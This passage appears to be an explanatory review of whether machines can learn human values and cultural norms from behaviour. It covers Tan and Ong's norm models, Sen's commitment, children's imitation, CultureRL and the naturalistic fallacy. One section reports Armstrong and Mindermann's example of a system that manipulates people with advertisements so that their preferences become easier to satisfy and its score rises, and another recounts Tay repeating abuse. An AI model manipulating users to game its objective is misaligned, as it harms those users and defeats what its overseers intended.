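Tan and Ong asked some participants how likely it was that the norm existed, what the characters wanted, and how they would act if they had certain desires or if the norm did or did not exist. These answers supplied the numbers for several models. About 50 other participants in each story judged how likely the norm and the desires were after seeing what the characters did. The researchers then measured how closely each model's inferences correlated with these judgements:

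| Model | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect what people want, and also affect what they do directly | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms affect what people do, but not what they want | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect what people do only by changing what they want | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favour the first model mainly because of the participants' answers they used to set the numbers. Participants thought that a norm would make a character more likely to want to comply, and also more likely to comply whether or not the character wanted to. The correlations are weaker support, since the first model came last of the three main models for trays and its average correlation was only slightly higher than the second model's (0.939 compared with 0.931).

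Participants became more confident that the norm existed when they saw someone comply, and less confident when they saw someone break it. If the onlooker then objected, participants' confidence rose again. Objections are especially informative because they show what one person expects of another, whereas compliance has another obvious explanation. If every cook passes onions, there may be a rule, or the cooks may just be generous.

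Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a machine starts with even odds that the kitchen has a sharing rule. Cooks pass an onion 90% of the time if there is a rule and 60% of the time if there isn't. When a cook keeps the onion, someone complains 50% of the time if there is a rule and 2% of the time if there isn't.

| What the machine sees | Probability of a rule |
|---|---|
| A cook passes an onion | 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60 |
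| A cook keeps an onion | 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.20 |
| A cook keeps an onion and someone complains | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.02) = 0.86 |

With these numbers, a broken rule and a complaint are better evidence than a rule that someone quietly kept. Neither a complaint nor silence is proof, though. Casey might simply like a tidy restaurant, which Tan and Ong's models allow for, and most people in the traffic-light experiment waited for green although nobody enforced the rule.

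Tan and Ong tested how people infer norms, not whether they infer them correctly. Many participants were already sure the norms existed, which made it harder to detect what they learned from seeing someone comply.

### Acting against one's own preferences

In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen raised a deeper objection to inferring preferences from choices. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. A cook acts from sympathy if she gives her neighbour an onion because she feels better when he does well, so helping him also serves her own welfare. If she gives it because she thinks it right, even though she expects to be worse off than if she had kept it, she acts from commitment.

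When a person helps someone else, an economist can always say that the person must have preferred to help, since they did. Sen objected that this makes the claim true by definition, whatever the person does. The word "preference" then covers the person's welfare, their choices and their view of what they ought to do, even though these can all differ.

A reward function has the same weakness. It can assign both cooks the same reward for passing an onion and predict their actions equally well. But suppose a machine tries to make each cook better off by bringing her neighbour a sack of onions. The sympathetic cook will be pleased that her neighbour is doing well, while the committed cook may gain only the few seconds she would have spent at the bridge.

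### People who know they are being watched

Most IRL methods also assume that people act as they would if nobody were learning from them. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates a buyer who has a reason to mislead the seller observing them. The buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller sees this choice and sets a price for each fruit, and then the buyer buys one. The buyer's enjoyment of the two fruits always adds up to 10, as do the two walking distances and the two prices.

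Suppose the buyer gets 9.5 from an orange and 0.5 from an apple, but the orange is 9 steps away and the apple only 1. Walking to the orange leaves her 9.5 − 9 = 0.5, while the apple leaves her 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. A buyer who thinks only of this choice will usually take the orange. The seller concludes that she must value oranges at about 9 or more, and charges accordingly. A shrewder buyer takes the apple, which leaves her 1 point worse off now but is worthwhile if it lowers the later price of the orange by more than 1.

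In the simulations, buyers who anticipated the seller's reasoning chose a nearby fruit even if they disliked it. They only maximised their own reward, using a model of how the seller would interpret their choices. Alon and colleagues had not programmed them to deceive. A seller who expected the trick learned nothing when a buyer chose a very close fruit, but treated a long walk to a fruit as strong evidence that the buyer liked it. Even more sophisticated buyers could do little to mislead this seller.

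The results suggest that actions reveal more about someone's values when faking those actions would require a large sacrifice. They also show that a machine needs to account for what people think it will do with its conclusions. If a restaurant used the kitchen recordings to award bonuses for teamwork, some cooks would pass onions just to look helpful. Too much suspicion can also do harm. Alon and colleagues mention related work in which unnecessarily sceptical agents stopped trusting each other and lost reward. The simulations involved no people, so they don't show how often real people would fake their behaviour in this way.

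The machine can also distort the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, then infers from their purchases that they really like the products. They show that a machine trying to satisfy uncertain preferences could score higher on its own measure by changing people's behaviour to fit wants that are easier to satisfy.

### Evidence besides actions

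Asking people to compare options can remove much of the ordinary ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues studied comparisons between short sequences of actions, such as fetching an onion or passing one. In theory, enough of these comparisons would determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. This requires people to make mistakes exactly as the noisily rational rule predicts, because the frequency of their mistakes shows how much better one option is than another. If people never made mistakes, their answers would show only how they rank the options.

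People can also explain themselves. A cook could say that she meant to share but panicked, which no recording of her movements would show. In the Dutch energy consultation, using people's written reasons brought estimates of their values closer to human judgements. But speech is behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies. The anti-rational cook might also say the opposite of what she means. To learn from what people say, a machine has to assume that they usually try to tell the truth and know something about their own motives. These assumptions are reasonable in most conversations, but less so when a cook is explaining herself to her manager.

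Response times can show how strongly someone prefers an option. If two cooks both pass every onion, one immediately and the other after a long pause, the pause suggests that the second cook found the decision closer. The Moral Machine data showed this pattern. Oliveira's group removed the moments when players stood still, and may have discarded useful evidence along with the irrelevant pauses.

What people blame others for is another clue to their values. *Modeling Morality in 3-D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) describes experiments in which participants could earn money by giving painful electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. They later judged similar choices by someone else, and blamed that person more when the choice caused more pain and less when it earned more money. How much participants themselves disliked causing harm affected how they weighed the pain against the money.

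The same experiments show how evidence from the brain can help when choices fit more than one explanation. Participants wanted more money to shock the stranger than to shock themselves. Suppose someone asks for £1 per shock to herself and £2 per shock to the stranger. The stranger's pain may matter to her twice as much as her own, or money earned by hurting the stranger may be worth half as much to her as money earned by hurting herself. Either would lead her to ask for the same amounts. In people who were more reluctant to harm the stranger than themselves, brain scans showed that a region involved in valuing rewards responded less to money earned by harming the stranger. Yu and colleagues found no matching difference in responses to pain, so the results favour the second explanation.

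Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which such evidence might separate even opposite motives. Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may be in love with him, have judged from his confidence that she will lose, and want to flatter him by letting him win. Her call is rational either way. Someone who could see how she reached her decision might be able to tell which motive she had, but would first have to know which of her brain signals represented the cards and which represented Bob.

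## Should a machine take its moral code from the culture around it?

Even if a machine correctly inferred what the people around it value, someone would still have to decide whether it should act on those values. Oliveira and colleagues think it should. In 2023 they wrote that constructing a universal moral code for AI was "difficult or even impossible", because cultures define morality differently. (Their 2025 article says only that it is "challenging".) If engineers built in a single code, they would impose one culture's morality on people who live by another. In their view, training on text from across the internet doesn't solve the problem, because the result is still "one-size-fits-all".

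Some researchers propose that AI systems should learn morals as children do, by watching the people around them and taking part. They cite evidence that the brain learns social norms with the same reward systems it uses for other kinds of learning. An AI system that kept learning this way could keep up as a culture's morals changed.

Moral codes differ between cultures. *Moral Learning* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Mbuti, a people of central Africa, think it wrong to steal from each other but acceptable to steal from outsiders. Some parts of Korea forbid marriage between first cousins, while Saudi Arabia permits it. But almost every culture has moral prohibitions, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that people everywhere are inclined to give at least some weight to other people's welfare. If they are right, engineers could build in a few common principles and let the machine learn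 how much each one matters locally.

### What toddlers learn from watching

The comparison with children depends partly on what children learn when they watch someone. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995), Andrew Meltzoff, who later worked on the kitchen-game experiment, tested whether toddlers copy what an adult does or what the adult is trying to do. He showed five unfamiliar objects to 40 children aged 18 months. One was a toy dumbbell that came apart with a firm pull. Some children saw him pull it apart, while others saw him try and fail because his hand slipped off the end. He then gave them the object for 20 seconds.

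| What the children saw | Trials in which they completed the act |
|---|---|
| The adult succeeded | 38 of 50 |
| The adult tried and failed | 40 of 50 |
| The adult handled the object but did not try the act | 10 of 50 |
| No demonstration | 12 of 50 |

The toddlers usually did what the adult had been trying to do, although they had never seen anyone do it. A behavioural clone trained on the failed attempts would have learned to let its hand slip. In a second experiment with 60 children, 60% of those who watched a person fail pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched a mechanical device make the same movements. The movements alone therefore did not suggest the goal to most children.

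It is less clear whether infants also consider why someone acts strangely. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, describe a well-known experiment in which 14-month-olds watched a woman switch on a lamp with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants later used their own foreheads, compared with 21% when she was using her hands to hold a blanket around herself. One interpretation is that the infants reasoned that she had to use her head when her hands were full, but must have had some reason to prefer it when they were free.

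Later experiments cast doubt on this interpretation. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* reports a similar difference, 71% against 29%, but it also reports that 73% of infants copied the woman with full hands if they had first got used to the blanket. The blanket may have distracted the others. Heimann and colleagues tested 63 children without explaining the blanket aloud. Just under half copied the head touch, and whether the adult's hands were visible made no significant difference. Their first study had only 10 children in the visible-hands condition, so it could have missed a real effect.

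### Copying steps that seem pointless

Older children often copy actions that have no visible use. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* traces the discovery to an experiment with a transparent puzzle box, in which children aged three and four copied steps that did nothing to release the reward. Researchers have since found this "over-imitation" in adults and in several cultures. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skip the useless steps, so they are better than children at extracting the goal and ignoring everything else.

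One explanation is that children see the extra steps as norms for how to do the task. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) found more support for this than for the alternatives that children want to bond with the demonstrator or misunderstand how the object works. But *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports high rates of over-imitation among children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment, even without social interaction. This fits better with the idea that people assume every deliberate step is necessary and may drop the useless ones later, with experience. Both explanations may be right for different tasks.

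Faithful copying is useful for learning conventions. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* describes the view that it lets children pick up rituals and customs whose purpose they can't see. A newcomer to a country where people bow can't tell what the bow achieves, so copying it exactly is safest. A machine that looked only for the goal of a meeting might leave out the bow as wasted movement.

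The evidence from children doesn't favour inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) over imitation, because Meltzoff's toddlers both inferred goals and copied actions. Of the ten who watched him move the objects around aimlessly, nine copied at least one of his movements.

Children don't always choose good people to copy. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports an experiment in which children copied the useless actions of antisocial and prosocial models equally. They preferred the prosocial model only once they knew there was more than one way to do the task.

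### Are values caught or taught?

In *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff (2020) studied something closer to a moral value. They had 96 infants aged 19 months watch a stranger drop pieces of fruit onto a tray. For half of them, he reached for the fruit but couldn't get it. For the rest, he threw the fruit down on purpose and didn't reach for it.

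In the first experiment, 58% of infants gave the man at least one piece of fruit when he reached, compared with 4% when he didn't. For the second, parents brought their infants in just before a meal or snack. These infants tried to eat the fruit more often, but 37.5% still gave him some when he reached, compared with none when he didn't. Across the two experiments, ten infants gave him every piece.

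Infants gave more often if they had siblings or came from cultural backgrounds that particularly value connection to the group, such as Asian and Hispanic backgrounds. Barragan and colleagues urge caution about both results because the sample was small and they had no data on family income or social class. *Human infants can override possessive tendencies to share valued items with others* reports similar links, with a warning against drawing causal conclusions from them. Nobody in the fruit experiments demonstrated giving for the infants to copy, so the results don't show that the infants had learned to give by watching others.

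Meltzoff nevertheless thinks children get most of their values by watching. In *AI can pick up cultural values by mimicking how kids learn*, a news item from I-LABS, his institute at the University of Washington, he describes values as "more 'caught' than 'taught'". He says parents model sharing and caring instead of drilling their children in particular tasks.

But parents and teachers also tell children what to do. *Family Income Affects Children's Altruistic Behavior in the Dictator Game* reports that about 15–20% of the Chinese children in the study gave away more than half of their stickers, apparently a higher share than in earlier, mostly Western studies. This may be because Chinese adults often tell children to give valued things to others. Teachers in almost every kindergarten tell the story of Kong Rong, a four-year-old who gave the biggest pears to his brothers and kept the smallest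 for himself. Unlike the fruit experiments, this study found no link between siblings and generosity.

Nichols calls learning from testimony, meaning what other people tell us, a critical part of moral learning. For example, in parts of south India, it is wrong to marry the child of your mother's sister or your father's brother, but not the child of your mother's brother or your father's sister. A grandmother can explain this rule in one sentence, but someone who only watched would need the family trees of many couples to notice the pattern, and still couldn't tell whether the missing marriages were forbidden or just unpopular.

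Nichols also distinguishes between thinking that people shouldn't do something and thinking that one has a duty to stop them. An observer can see the difference only when someone breaks the rule in front of others. A machine that learns only from actions therefore has less evidence than a child, who can also listen and ask questions.

### How much does generosity vary?

In a 2005 study, Joseph Henrich and colleagues used bargaining games such as the Ultimatum Game to compare 15 small-scale societies. The average offer ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to more than half in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. People were generally more generous in societies that traded more in markets and gained more from cooperation in everyday life. Individual characteristics such as age and wealth did not consistently predict how people played.

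Armin Falk and colleagues surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries for a study published in 2018. Their measure of altruism combined people's willingness to give to good causes with how much of a windfall they would donate. Average altruism differed between countries, but people within the same country differed much more. A person's country is therefore only a weak guide to how generous they are likely to be.

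Culture also affects how people interpret a situation. In the Maasai experiment that Oliveira and colleagues mention, the anthropologist Lee Cronk had men play a trust game. One player sends money to another, the amount increases before it arrives, and the second player decides how much to return. Cronk told some of the men that this was an *osotua* game, referring to a Maasai bond between people who help each other in times of need. In those games, both players gave less, and the first player expected less in return.

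A machine that inferred values from the two versions might conclude that the men in the *osotua* games cared less about each other. A more likely explanation is that people give *osotua* gifts in response to need, and nobody in the games was in need. To learn a moral code from behaviour, a machine has to know how people understand their situation, and their movements may not show this.

### Teaching a culture to a language model

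Language models offer another way to adapt AI to a culture, because they can learn from what people say. In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about subjects such as religion, work and family. They picked 62 questions on which the most common answer differs between countries, and turned each country's most common answer into a written norm.

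They then trained a small language model by reinforcement learning. For each question, a second model compared the small model's answer with the relevant norms. An answer earned 1 point if it supported a norm, lost 1 if it contradicted any of them, and scored 0 if it was evasive or unrelated. Unlike IRL, this method takes its standard from a survey instead of from behaviour.

Zhao and colleagues compared this method with training on example answers for nine countries, including Bangladesh, Germany and Iraq. They trained a separate model for each country, and also a single model for all nine. One test measured how closely a model's answers matched a country's survey answers. Another measured how well it identified content such as hate speech in the country's main language. These are the average scores out of 100:

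| Cultural training | Match with survey answers | Identifying harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 41.2 |
| Example answers, one country per model | 75.9 | 42.7 |
| Written norms, one country per model | 79.5 | 48.3 |
| Example answers, one model for all nine | 79.5 | 42.1 |
| Written norms, one model for all nine | 82.8 | 48.2 |

The survey result is weaker evidence than it looks because the norms came from the same survey. The harmful-content test is more informative, since the models had not trained on that task. Training on norms improved the score by about 7 points, while training on examples hardly changed it. The single model for all nine countries also matched the surveys better than separate models did, perhaps because it trained on nine times as many questions.

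Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, tried a training method closer to a child's experience. They had a large language model act out conversations between two people, each with private goals, in settings adapted to a culture, so a bar in London might become a teahouse in Suzhou. A model also labelled each turn with the speaker's intention and whether it reflected a cultural expectation. They then trained smaller models on the conversations and the intentions.

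The researchers tested seven of these smaller models on 44 survey questions, asking them to answer as people from China, Germany, Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom. They measured the gap between the models' answers and real people's, where zero is a perfect match. The gap shrank for six models, in the best case from 0.60 to 0.51, and grew for the seventh from 0.482 to 0.488. Further tests indicated that the conversations and the intentions both contributed to the improvement.

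But the smaller models learned from a larger model's portrayal of how people in Suzhou behave, not from observing anyone there. The researchers had guided that portrayal with published descriptions of national cultures, and the smaller models would have learned any clichés it contained.

The language-model methods cover far more of a moral code than the onion game does. But they measure success against people's survey answers, so they can't show whether people live by those answers.

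### From what people do to what they ought to do

A machine can learn that the cooks in a kitchen share one onion in five, but that doesn't show that one in five is the right number. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) makes this objection to learning ethics from observation alone. "Values" can mean what people find desirable, which researchers can observe, or ethical principles, which they can't. Inferring that something is right just because people do it or believe it is right is a form of the naturalistic fallacy.

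Kim, Donaldson and Hooker's simplest example is the argument that few people are honest, so dishonesty is ethical. The argument would be valid if we added the premise that machines ought to reflect the values and preferences we observe in people. But they reject this premise, because most people cheat a little and some societies have practised slavery.

The paper's example of the practical danger is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft shut it down after it began to reply in kind. A robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching considerate pedestrians, but on a crowded New York street the same method might have produced what the paper calls a "demon wheelchair". The designers got good behaviour by choosing good people for it to watch, which was already an ethical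 decision.

Someone who wants machines to learn from a culture could defend a more modest premise, for example that newcomers should respect local customs unless those customs harm people. Many travellers would accept something like this, and it gives a reason for machines to learn the customs. But a machine can't learn the premise by watching people, and it also needs some standard of harm to apply the exception.

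Kim, Donaldson and Hooker want designers to start with principles justified without observation. They suggest three: acting only on reasons that everyone could act on, maximising utility, and respecting people's autonomy. Observation then shows whether an action meets the principles' conditions. For example, respect for autonomy might require a machine to leave a cook's onions alone unless she agrees to share them, and the machine would have to learn from her whether she agrees.

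This gives facts and principles separate roles, but it doesn't settle whose principles to use. The paper criticises another project for relying on the intuitions of professional ethicists, partly because experts disagree, but philosophers also disagree about these three principles.

Even decent people's conduct can be wrong for a machine to copy. A human cook who uses most of her onions herself has her own interests to look after. A machine that learns her reward function will also favour its own pot, although it may have no interests that justify this.

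### Norms as reasons and preferences as values

In 2017, Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz objected that IRL alone doesn't capture the role of norms in ethical life. Norms often depend on the past, and moral judgments depend on what someone could have done instead. If a cook promised last week to share her onions tonight, she has a reason to pass one now, but a reward function that depends only on the current state of the kitchen can't represent that reason.

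Engineers could partly answer this by including promises among the inputs and modelling norms separately from desires, as Tan and Ong did. The machine could then predict that a promise will affect what the cook does, but it might still not treat promises as binding on itself.

Arnold and his colleagues favoured a hybrid, in which explicit ethical rules limit what a machine learns from observation. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reply that this doesn't solve the problem, because a machine that learns moral norms within those limits is still deriving what ought to be from what is. That is a fair point about justification, but a rule against insults might have stopped Tay from repeating them, whatever the rule's philosophical basis.

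*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, published in 2024 by Zhi-Xuan Tan and colleagues, argues that preferences carry too little meaning to represent values. Calling a cook stingy describes what she does and criticises her for it, while a number for how much she wants to keep her onions does neither. The paper also argues that some values have no common scale, so a single total can't represent how people weigh them.

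More detailed reward functions, such as those that score each named value separately, would answer part of this objection. They would show that fairness had influenced a decision, but the scores would still need a common scale before the machine could add them up.

Tan and colleagues propose instead that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A kitchen assistant might then have to share onions evenly even if the human cooks don't. People in different cultures could agree on different standards, but their current behaviour would not be the standard. The negotiations would need to be fair, which may be hard to arrange where some people have much more power than others.

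### Learning prejudice along with kindness

Children can pick up racial bias from watching adults, and Oliveira and colleagues accept that an AI system could learn stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination in the same way. They suggest two kinds of filter. One would monitor what the system learns from. The other would monitor what it does and block behaviour that is discriminatory or breaks the laws or principles of the society it works in.

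The filters would catch obvious cases, such as the messages that people sent to Tay. Prejudice in ordinary actions is harder to detect. Suppose a cook passes onions to colleagues from her own town 30% of the time and to everyone else 20% of the time. Each refusal looks innocent, because she usually keeps her onions whoever asks. A filter would have to compare the rates over many evenings and know where everyone came from.

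The filter also needs a standard. If it uses local law, it will let legal discrimination through. If it uses an outside standard, such as a list of human rights, the designers have brought back a universal moral code, though a much shorter one. This may be a sensible compromise, since a code that rules out only a few serious wrongs still allows most customs. But it means giving up the idea that a machine should take its whole moral code from the culture around it.

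People could also misuse a machine that is good at fitting in. Oliveira and colleagues warn that someone could use one to mimic a person's cultural identity and win their trust, on a scale no human impostor could manage.

### People who differ from the average

A machine that learns a group's average can be wrong about most people in the group. In the kitchen game, Latino participants shared more on average than White participants. But if sharing had followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen White participant would have shared more than a randomly chosen Latino participant about 39% of the time. An assistant that used a user's ethnicity to decide how generous to be would be acting on a stereotype, even if it had measured the average correctly.

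Written norms can hide disagreement even more thoroughly. Suppose 60% of a country agrees with a survey statement and 40% disagrees. CultureRL would turn agreement into the norm and penalise the model for disagreeing. If the model learned to agree every time, it would still score about 76 out of 100 for matching that country's answers, assuming the usual base-2 version of the measure. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model represents the minority at all.

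The hierarchical models described earlier partly solve this problem because they adjust the group's average to fit each person. This helps a machine predict what a dissenter will do, but it doesn't determine whose side the machine should take. If a family expects a daughter to give up her job and she refuses, a machine that understands all of them perfectly still has to decide whether to help her look for work.

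### When a moral code changes

The 2023 preprint presents the ability to adapt to changing morals as a key advantage of learning from behaviour. The researchers didn't test this, since they trained each agent once on recordings from a single round. If a continually updated machine gave equal weight to the last ten years of behaviour and a custom changed overnight, 70% of its evidence would still come from the old custom three years later. Using a shorter period would let it catch up sooner, but would also make it easier for a few people to mislead it.

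Moral codes often change because some people come to reject what everyone around them does. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' idea of internal alignment, in which people revise their principles to fit their feelings about particular individuals, is one account of how this happens. Formally, a person chooses new weights on her principles to minimise

the sum, over everyone she knows, of (how much she values them − how much her principles imply she should)².

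Suppose a cook gives a weight of 0.3 to her in-group and 0.1 to all people, and that only these two principles matter here. She becomes friends with an outsider and now values him at 0.5, although her principles imply 0.1. She also knows another outsider and a colleague from her in-group. The sum is smallest when she changes the weights to 0.1 for her in-group and 0.3 for all people:

| Person | Value her old principles imply | How much she values them now | Value her new principles imply |
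|---|---|---|---|
| Her new friend | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The other outsider | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Her colleague | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A single friendship has tripled the weight her principles give to every outsider, without anyone around her setting an example. Hatred can lower that weight in the same way. If the first outsider had robbed her and she had come to value him at −0.1, the best fit would give her in-group a weight of 0.4 and all people a weight of 0, so every outsider would count for nothing.

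People can also remove the conflict without becoming more generous. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that the father in their example, who learns that his child is gay, might make an exception for his child or love the child less. In their account, an admired moral leader can change a society's values within a generation, and the change can last longer if people keep telling stories about the leader. A demagogue can use the same process to make people care less about outsiders.

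The account explains how values change but not which changes are improvements. It also suggests a limit on machines that learn from a group's average behaviour. The cook's friendship changes her principles before it changes anyone else's, so at first she is one unusual person in the data. The machine would follow her only after many others had changed their behaviour too, and it would follow them just as readily if they had all become crueller.
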